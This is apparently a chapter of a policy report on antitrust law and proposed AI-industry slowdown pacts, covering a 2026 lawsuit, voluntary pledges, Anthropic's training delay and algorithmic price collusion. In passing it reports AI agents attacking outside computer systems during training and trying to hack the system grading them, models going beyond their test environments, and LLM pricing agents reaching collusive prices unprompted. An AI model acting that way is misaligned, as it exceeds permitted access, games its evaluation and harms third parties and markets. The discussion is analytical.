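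Antitrust authorities have also challenged agreements to slow technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the car manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An AI slowdown would be meant to protect the public, whereas those agreements held back a technology that protected it. But the engineers' case makes it hard for defendants to rely on that difference under American law.

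The law also limits how an industry can enforce a pact. American dress designers once refused to sell to shops that carried copies of their designs, and their guild employed inspectors and fined members who broke its rules. The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 that this system was illegal even if the copying was wrongful. In 1948, the Court's Paramount decision led to the breakup of the studio-owned theater chains that had enforced the film industry's Production Code.

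### The broadcasters' advertising code

From 1952, the National Association of Broadcasters' television code limited the minutes of commercials per hour and how often they could interrupt a program. It also prohibited advertising two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute. The limits probably pleased viewers, but they also made airtime scarcer, and the Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that they raised its price.

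In *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982), Judge Harold Greene held that the rule against promoting unrelated products in one short commercial was illegal per se. It forced some companies to buy more time than they wanted, which increased demand for the broadcasters' airtime. He decided that the limits on advertising minutes and program interruptions needed a trial. The association settled before trial, and by early 1983 it had abandoned the entire code, including rules on program content that the government had not challenged.

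The code had also banned commercials for spirits, and after it ended the big networks kept refusing them for their own commercial reasons. But limits on commercials during children's programs returned only when Congress imposed them in 1990. Ending a pact therefore does the least damage where its members would have held back anyway.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies violated section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of their competing models. They want triple damages and an order ending the agreement, and they hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

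*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs say the companies made their agreement in public, whereas cartel cases usually depend on secret meetings. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. The plaintiffs say SpaceXAI's Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the proposal that day. The plaintiffs add that company representatives had been meeting in a working group since July.

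Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs instead cite the companies' own remarks about antitrust law to argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a government waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

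A proposal made in public can still be unlawful. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, described on a call with stock analysts the terms on which it would end a price war with its only major rival. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. But the commission acted under its own statute, which covers invitations that nobody accepts, whereas the *Buist* plaintiffs need to prove an actual agreement.

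The plaintiffs' theory of harm is also unusual, because subscription prices did not rise. They say that subscribers were paying for steady improvements as well as for the current model. If the companies agree to improve their models more slowly, a subscriber pays the same for less. The plaintiffs call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge".

Proving that overcharge will be difficult. Levine reports that the plaintiffs concede that no effect on products has appeared yet, because models take months to develop and the alleged agreement dates from September. If one does appear, they would still have to estimate how fast the models would have improved without the agreement. They argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest. That argument may help them obtain a court order against the agreement, but it would not establish the amount of damages.

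The evidence of an agreement has gaps too. An executive can agree that the industry should slow down without promising to do so, and the working group could have discussed safety tests without discussing pace. The statements Levine and Stan describe include no specific limit that a company could be accused of exceeding. SpaceXAI has the best chance of getting out of the case because the July statement and Lehane's confirmation involved only the other three companies.

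If the plaintiffs did prove an agreement on pace, their legal position would be much stronger. They would compare the agreement to a limit on output and ask the court to condemn it outright. The companies would probably reply that they were setting safety standards, so the rule of reason should apply. Even under that rule, the engineers' case would bar them from arguing just that faster competition is dangerous.

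As of October 3, 2026, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded and the court had not certified a class. The companies' responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference was set for December 23.

The case shows how antitrust law can weaken a pact even before a court rules. An agreement lasts longer if its members set clear limits, exchange data to check compliance and arrange compensation in advance, as many cartels did. But each of these steps would give a plaintiff better evidence, so companies worried about lawsuits may keep their promises vague, which makes defection harder to identify.

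### The request for an exemption

Amodei's essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Earlier in 2026, senators working on the annual defense bill had already secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in it, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

The companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the leading companies were trying to protect their position by keeping competitors out. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson questioned their sincerity in asking for safety regulation and antitrust protection at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.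 Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, according to Huamani's (2026) *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*.

The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The main existing routes offer different kinds of protection.

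| Route | What it offers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying together for a law | Immunity for the lobbying | Any private pact made in the meantime |
| A standards body | The rule of reason, and only single damages for a body that notifies the government | Member companies, which still face triple damages |
| A registered joint research venture | The rule of reason and single damages for its members | Most limits on members' separate research |
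| A Justice Department review letter | A statement of whether the department intends to sue | Suits by customers or states |
| A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defense against antitrust suits | Anything outside the plan that the government approves |

These routes work much better for shared safety tests than for a slowdown. A joint laboratory could study how to control AI systems, but its members would get no special protection for a promise to slow their own research.

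Companies can also misuse standards bodies to keep out competing products. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal lost by four votes. The steel companies had raised safety concerns about plastic, but in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) the Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity.

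The Defense Production Act comes closest to what a slowdown would need. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let competing companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. But the administration has to sponsor and supervise the agreement. Donald Trump had rejected calls to regulate AI and described efforts to limit it as part of a "conspiracy", so his administration was unlikely to sponsor one.

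### For and against

The best argument for an exemption is that a company may be unable to slow down safely on its own, yet risks huge damages if it coordinates with others. Suppose 40 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an agreement made the service worth 5 percent less for a year. The subscribers' loss would be $480 million, and triple damages would be $1.44 billion. Any one of the companies could have to pay the whole amount, with no right to make the others contribute. That could discourage even companies that would probably win in court from coordinating.

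An exemption would also let the companies write down clear limits and hire inspectors. Congress could require government officials to attend the talks, ban discussion of prices and set a date for the exemption to expire. In the engineers' case, the Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide when competition is too dangerous. Asking Congress for an exemption follows that ruling, and even the *Buist* plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking.

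Opponents reasonably reply that an exemption permits restraint without requiring any. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse". The companies would choose which restraints to accept, and could prefer those that burden smaller rivals, as the large comics publishers did. Discussing the pace of development could also reveal plans for new products and investment, making it easier to collude on prices. And if lawmakers took the pact as a reason not to legislate, the companies would need to do only enough to keep lawmakers from acting, as in Maxwell and colleagues' model.

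The charge that a pact shields its members from competition is less convincing when applied to a simple slowdown. If four leading companies improve their models more slowly and everyone else carries on, the others catch up. A slowdown protects the leaders only if they can also hold back outsiders, for example by persuading chip suppliers not to sell to them or by making their own standards a condition for selling AI. An antitrust exemption that covered limits on the members' own work, but not refusals to deal with outsiders, would avoid most of that danger. It would also make the pact less likely to last, because gatekeepers such as chip suppliers could not help enforce it.

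Congress tried something similar in 1990, when it exempted the television industry from antitrust liability for three years so that it could agree on guidelines about violence, but did not require an agreement. ABC, CBS and NBC announced joint standards in December 1992, with a year left. Many legislators were not satisfied, and in 1996 Congress required new television sets to include a chip that lets parents block violent programs.

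A law that directly limited AI development would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would not need an agreement with one another. It would also bind companies that never wanted to slow down, at least within the country that passed it. An antitrust exemption is easier to defend as a temporary measure while Congress writes such a law than as a replacement for one.

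## Restraint among AI companies, 2023 to 2026

AI companies began making joint safety promises in 2023, but for three years almost none of those promises required anyone to slow down. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies said publicly that the industry should slow down. By early December one of those companies, Anthropic, had delayed a training run, but the companies had not announced any common limit.

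### Pledges before 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. Among other things, they promised to test models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. On protecting weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores partly reflect secrecy, because a company that protects its weights well but discloses nothing about it also scores zero.

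At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a framework setting thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In principle this could stop a product, but each company chose its own thresholds, much as members of Responsible Care had set their own targets. In 2025 the evaluation organization METR counted 12 companies that had published such a framework.

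*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of governing AI, from court rules on sentencing software to the EU's AI Act, and judged frontier companies' voluntary commitments to be the weakest in design. One analyst made all the ratings, so they are best read as an informed opinion.

Some frameworks also let a company loosen its commitments if a rival doesn't show similar restraint. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and still protects the public better than the other developer does. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models outpaced its safety measures. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, an essay imagining how a pause might go, quotes a softer rule from the policy's third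 version. Anthropic must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a lead, which means a company with no lead would not have to delay.

These clauses make sense because a company that stops alone may lose its position without making anyone safer. They resemble tit for tat because each company's restraint depends on what its rivals do. But one careless company can release all the others from their commitments, including those that would gladly have kept them. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) had proposed the opposite arrangement. If a developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer would pause, the others would be told and would pause related work too, and all would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

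### From a petition to a plan

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a country or worldwide.

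The employees wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, which is how a party to a prisoner's dilemma would describe its position. They did not promise to slow anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge can matter a great deal in an assurance game, where each party is willing to restrain itself but doubts that the others will.

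Some restraint already followed accidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems during training, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) mentioned in August that OpenAI then paused training for two weeks.

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the attack, in which the agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. The other was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI. He thought this had been speeding up progress since roughly the summer and could outrun people's ability to control the results.

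The plan had three steps.

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access its employees have. These *embedded evaluators* would check whether it kept its safety commitments, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law required it.
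3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Amodei proposed a slowdown, not a halt to training models, to gain time for safety research, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Customers might also lose less from a slowdown than it seems. At a conference three days later, Amodei estimated that companies were getting only 5 or 10 percent of the value that existing AI could give them.

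Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the essay that day, but none named a limit. Hassabis wrote that the details still "need working through" (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

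### Meta refuses

On September 15, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each company already has good reason to train its models safely and can choose its own pace. Companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). They also risk losing customers, who won't want agents that fail to do what they ask.

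Zuckerberg cited Meta's own conduct as evidence. He said the company had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, adding, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." He also said Meta was using most of its computing power to serve people, not to race toward recursive self-improvement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, noted that this closely resembled the view of Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia. Huang said companies should pause if they find a product unsafe but otherwise "run as fast as they can".

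This is a serious argument, because a company that acts alone needs no waiver and doesn't have to trust its rivals. Meta apparently gave up months of sales. But customers mainly punish failures they notice and are affected by. An agent could do exactly what its user wanted while harming someone else, and the user might never find out.

Liability covers harm to outsiders, but it deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If an accident could cost $500 billion and the company could pay at most $100 billion, four-fifths of the loss would fall on other people. Victims also have to trace the harm to the company. Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it cannot ensure safety by itself, and Mowshowitz (2026) takes the same view in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

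Meta's refusal would matter to a pact even if its models were not the best, because an outsider can weaken a pact by catching up while the members hold back.

### The White House Accord

Zuckerberg did sign a different document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it with Donald Trump on September 29. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control.

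1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

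The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord itself imposes no legal duties but leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

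The four layers don't limit how fast a company may advance, so Zuckerberg and Huang could sign without contradicting what they had said two weeks earlier. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed at the White House that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. The Accord is shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure, at least for companies that already had internal controls.

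The agreement could still improve safety. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had gone beyond their test environments, and a good auditor might catch the next case sooner. But auditors of controls, like Responsible Care's auditors, can end up confirming that a company has a system without requiring any particular result. An internal team also has little effect if managers ignore it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

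### A delay, a waiting period and a yardstick

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI and Google also kept updating their models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities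 research to safety and security.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up some of the lost time, though far from all.

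In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. For the speed limit, he suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to develop the next one. Anthropic itself would wait 14 days as an experiment.

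How much work a company loses by waiting depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose the new model makes research 25 percent faster. During a 14-day wait the company keeps working with the old model, so it loses only 3.5 days' worth of work at the old pace. It loses 15 days' worth in a 60-day wait and 22.5 in a 90-day wait. If the new model doubles the pace instead, a 14-day wait loses 14 days' worth. The rule therefore slows a company most when its progress is accelerating most, as intended. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait it recommends for everyone, as one would expect from a company that fears waiting alone.

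OpenAI proposed limiting capability itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on November 23 that Jakub Pachocki had called for such limits. A week later, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the limits as something the AI companies would agree on together.

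Pachocki suggested using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and if it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Companies could agree that nobody may go below a certain perplexity without first showing adequate safeguards. The measure is attractive because it is a single number that every company can calculate.

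A limit on perplexity alone would leave gaps, however. A company could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, and keep making its models more capable without predicting text any better. The Sugar Institute's refiners met every week to close gaps of this kind, and AI companies would probably need to revise their measure often too.

### Promises, actions and what outsiders can check

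| Step | What the companies promised | What had happened by early December 2026 | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI would give them employee-like access | Anthropic had begun working with them | Whatever the evaluators could see and were free to publish |
| White House Accord | Four layers of controls and audits | Six companies had signed | The text and signatures; audit reports go to each company's board |
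| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | Anthropic had moved the start to January | Amodei's account, unless evaluators confirm it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No use of a new frontier model in capabilities research for 14 days | Anthropic had adopted the rule | Nothing from outside, since it concerns internal use |
| OpenAI's capability limits | A proposal for companies to agree on | No agreed limit | Perplexity figures, if companies publish them honestly |
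| Meta's own pace | Most computing power for serving people | Meta had delayed one agent by several months | The release dates, but not the reasons or the use of computing power |

Releases are the easiest part of a company's model development for outsiders to see, and they did not slow that autumn. This is weak evidence against the companies' sincerity, because models take months to develop and Anthropic delayed a model that it had not yet begun to train. Release schedules are also a poor way to detect defection. By the time a rival releases a model that breaks an agreed limit, it may have been using that model in its own research for months.

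Most of these steps are company policies, not parts of a pact. Anthropic did not make its delay conditional on other companies delaying too, and no rival had promised to match it, so a rival that trained at full speed in December was not defecting from an agreement.

### Would a slowdown pact hold?

In the earlier two-party example, a member with a discount factor of 0.9 breaks the pact once its lasting gain from defecting is worth more than 4.8 periods of profit. AI companies have unusual reason to expect such a gain. A better model can help its owner build the next one, so a lead of a few months might grow until rivals can no longer catch up. If so, even a harsh response would come too late. If progress is less self-reinforcing, a defector's lead would shrink as rivals resumed work, and the pact would be more like an ordinary cartel. No company can be sure which is true, and one that sees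 even a modest chance of a permanent lead is strongly tempted to defect.

Embedded evaluators are the most promising part of the plan because they could cut the time it takes to detect a violation from months to days. Their role would be like that of the auditors who certified each member's sales for the pre-insulated pipe cartel. But a pact would require evaluators to share at least a summary of their findings with rival companies. It would also need a clear rule for evaluators to check, and the companies have not set a maximum pace. The companies have a legal reason to stay vague while *Buist v. Anthropic* is pending. The plan also has no equivalent of a cartel's compensation scheme.

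The small number of frontier companies helps, but those outside matter a great deal. Meta has refused, and Chinese developers never took part. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. An eight-month lead would allow eight months of delay in total, not eight months every year, unless China also slows or export controls widen the gap. ABC News reports that Amodei considered a joint speed limit with rival governments harder to reach than a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, or an agreement to test models before release.

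Suppliers of chips and computing power are the obvious gatekeepers that could restrain companies outside an agreement. A company that could not buy enough chips would profit much less from defecting. American broadcasters refused liquor commercials to protect their beer revenue, but Nvidia has no similar incentive because it earns more when AI companies race. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly opposed a slowdown, so Nvidia is unlikely to enforce one voluntarily.

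The threat of regulation was stronger than ever before. When Amodei's first essay appeared, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. Lotz noted at the end of November that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, an industry facing such a threat voluntarily restrains itself enough to make a law seem unnecessary. The Accord fits that pattern better than Amodei's proposals do, because Amodei asked for a law.

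The companies' leaders and many of their researchers say they share a fear of the technology, as the biologists of 1974 did. But the biologists put off experiments they could have done immediately, while the AI companies agreed on a direction and kept building. Anthropic's delay is closer to what the biologists did, because it postpones a particular piece of work for only six weeks. If OpenAI and Google had postponed their next training runs for the same six weeks, the three companies would have kept roughly the same relative positions, but Meta and the Chinese companies would have gained six weeks on them.

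### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when safety slows them down. The experiment paired participants recruited online as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's current choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps.

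| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The table shows a player's earnings for one round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so it averaged nine. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

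These rules give each player a strong incentive to choose unsafe. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safe earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize and its expected earnings rise to about 99 points, even in the group with the highest risk. If both always choose unsafe in that group, each can expect only about 7 points.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a 90 percent maximum risk did not choose unsafe less often than those facing 60 percent, and a separate test of players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In a later analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. When the two players were level and one had just chosen safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe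 next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe.

Falling behind also mattered, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two full statistical models, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent after a round in which both players had chosen safe. In the other, which left out players' first-round choices, the increase was about 27 percent and not statistically significant. In the first model, the effect slightly reversed after a round in which the player had chosen unsafe and its rival had chosen safe.

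The experiment also had no agreement to break, so it does not test a pact directly. Unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, while a real company can impose much of the risk on others, so the experiment may understate the temptation a company faces. Still, the stronger result suggests that one visible lapse could spread quickly, even among people who don't especially like taking risks. The clauses that let companies relax when a rival does would formally permit that reaction.

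### The case that the pledges serve the companies

Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was a maneuver for the elections or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written for the companies' own benefit.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is sincere but puts commercial ambition first. Karpf writes that Amodei called for a slowdown when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, the proposed rules would burden Anthropic least because they would require rivals to adopt testing and auditing that it already does. Karpf adds that the company could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way.

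Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would work beside people earning far more, since entry-level jobs there pay around $400,000. Good evaluators would eventually apply for those jobs, and the rest would be outmatched. If funders with a stake in Anthropic paid them comparable salaries, that would also compromise their independence. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which failed to check Enron's books properly. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is understaffed and too close to Anthropic, and that the company can revoke any authority METR has.

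Other critics object that the pledges demand too little. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits", because a company may pass each threshold once it has shown enough safeguards. Mowshowitz criticizes what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic stays near the front and uses its example to improve its rivals. Amodei says that recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in it. Mowshowitz replies that a company near the front also pushes the others to build superintelligence faster, and that this harm outweighs the benefit if even the best company's precautions are inadequate.

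Karpf's point about government backing fits the history of the nuclear industry's inspectors, who had a regulator and insurers behind them. But Amodei also wants governments to require embedded evaluators, so the objection applies mainly to the voluntary stage. Parts of the November essay are hard to explain as capture. Amodei opposed using a federal law to stop states from going further in most areas, and said complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking rules to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points. The training delay partly met Sacks's challenge, since Anthropic did not wait for the government.

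None of this rules out self-interest, because a leading company has the least to lose by waiting. Similarly, players in the race experiment who were ahead after a safe round tended to keep choosing safe. Anthropic's commitment would face a harder test if the company fell behind, when its own policy would no longer require it to delay.

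## Could obedient AI enforce an agreement between its owners?

Under the AI companies' pledges, rivals may not learn of a breach for months, and each company can rewrite its own policy. Obedient AI might fix both weaknesses. It has no aims of its own, but its owner could use it to police an agreement.

1. The AI can watch rivals continuously, so its owner learns of a defection almost at once.
2. The AI can carry out the promised retaliation immediately.
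3. The owner can show rivals that its AI contains a promise to hold back, and that the owner cannot secretly break this promise.

Fast monitoring and retaliation would strengthen an ordinary agreement between competitors who deal with each other repeatedly. A promise that rivals can inspect could make restraint worthwhile even for competitors who meet only once.

### What speed is worth

In the running example, a defector earns 16 per period instead of 10 until the other party responds, and 4 per period afterward. If the response takes four periods, the agreement holds only if the discount factor is at least about 0.84. If AI cuts the lag to one period, 0.5 is enough.

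Speed also helps deter defection when the gains outlast the punishment. At a discount factor of 0.9, a lasting gain worth 19 is enough to break the pact if the lag is four periods, but it takes a gain worth 48 if the lag is one period.

This assumes that retaliation can be as fast as detection. Software can match a price cut within seconds, but a laboratory that learns of a rival's secret training run on the day it starts may still need months to complete its own.

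### Evidence from pricing software

Sellers already use software to track and respond to one another's prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that automated repricing moved competition to machine speed. In 2015, more than a third of vendors in a sample of best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs could learn to sustain high prices without being told to. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each action in each situation and updates it by trial and error. Two programs repeatedly chose among 15 prices, remembering only the previous period's prices. They earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have earned over ordinary competition.

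To check whether the high prices were just a result of poor learning, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their old prices. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95 percent of cases. When the programs gave the next period a weight of only 0.35, the extra profit fell to 16 percent of what a cartel would have earned, a drop consistent with the theory of repeated games.

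The programs learned very slowly, however. In a typical setting they took about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is 19 months even if they change prices every minute.

Language models do not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two model-based agents set prices against each other. Each agent had plain-language instructions to maximize long-term profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation. The agents could communicate only through their prices, yet they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. An August 2026 update of the study reports the same result for GPT-5.2.

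Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected prices and profits. Instructions that stressed long-term profit a second time led to profits close to a monopolist's, while instructions that mentioned selling more by lowering the price led to lower prices. Fish and colleagues also reset some simulations and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so concern about retaliation was at least part of the reason prices were high.

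Real sellers differ from one another more than two agents in a laboratory do, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines whether collusion can survive such differences. In Fish and colleagues' own checks, prices stayed high despite differences in demand and in the firms' pricing algorithms.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must disclose their prices, so the software could monitor competitors almost perfectly. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in four kinds of behavior, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within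 four weeks, and about 20 percent of stations met this test.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that affect their profits, so Assad and colleagues used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt. In a summary of the results, Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, report that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent and that the effect came from stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent if all of them adopted, and did not rise if only some did. An earlier working paper by Assad and others estimated the increase at 9 percent overall and 28 percent in two-station markets where both adopted, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

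Where every station had adopted the pricing software, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately. This is consistent with fast retaliation discouraging price cuts. But the researchers inferred from stations' behavior which ones used the software, and they could not see its rules or whether neighboring stations had bought the same product.

These studies support the premises about monitoring and retaliation. They provide little evidence about promises, because the sellers had not made any. The petrol stations' owners could have overridden their software at any time, but according to the developers, most let it run without intervening. Perhaps this was because a price cut earns almost nothing when rivals match it at once.

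### Programs that read each other

A promise that rivals can inspect could sustain restraint without later retaliation. The standard version of this idea is Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 concept of *program equilibrium*. Each competitor submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action for its owner. The programs are in equilibrium if neither owner could do better by submitting a different one.

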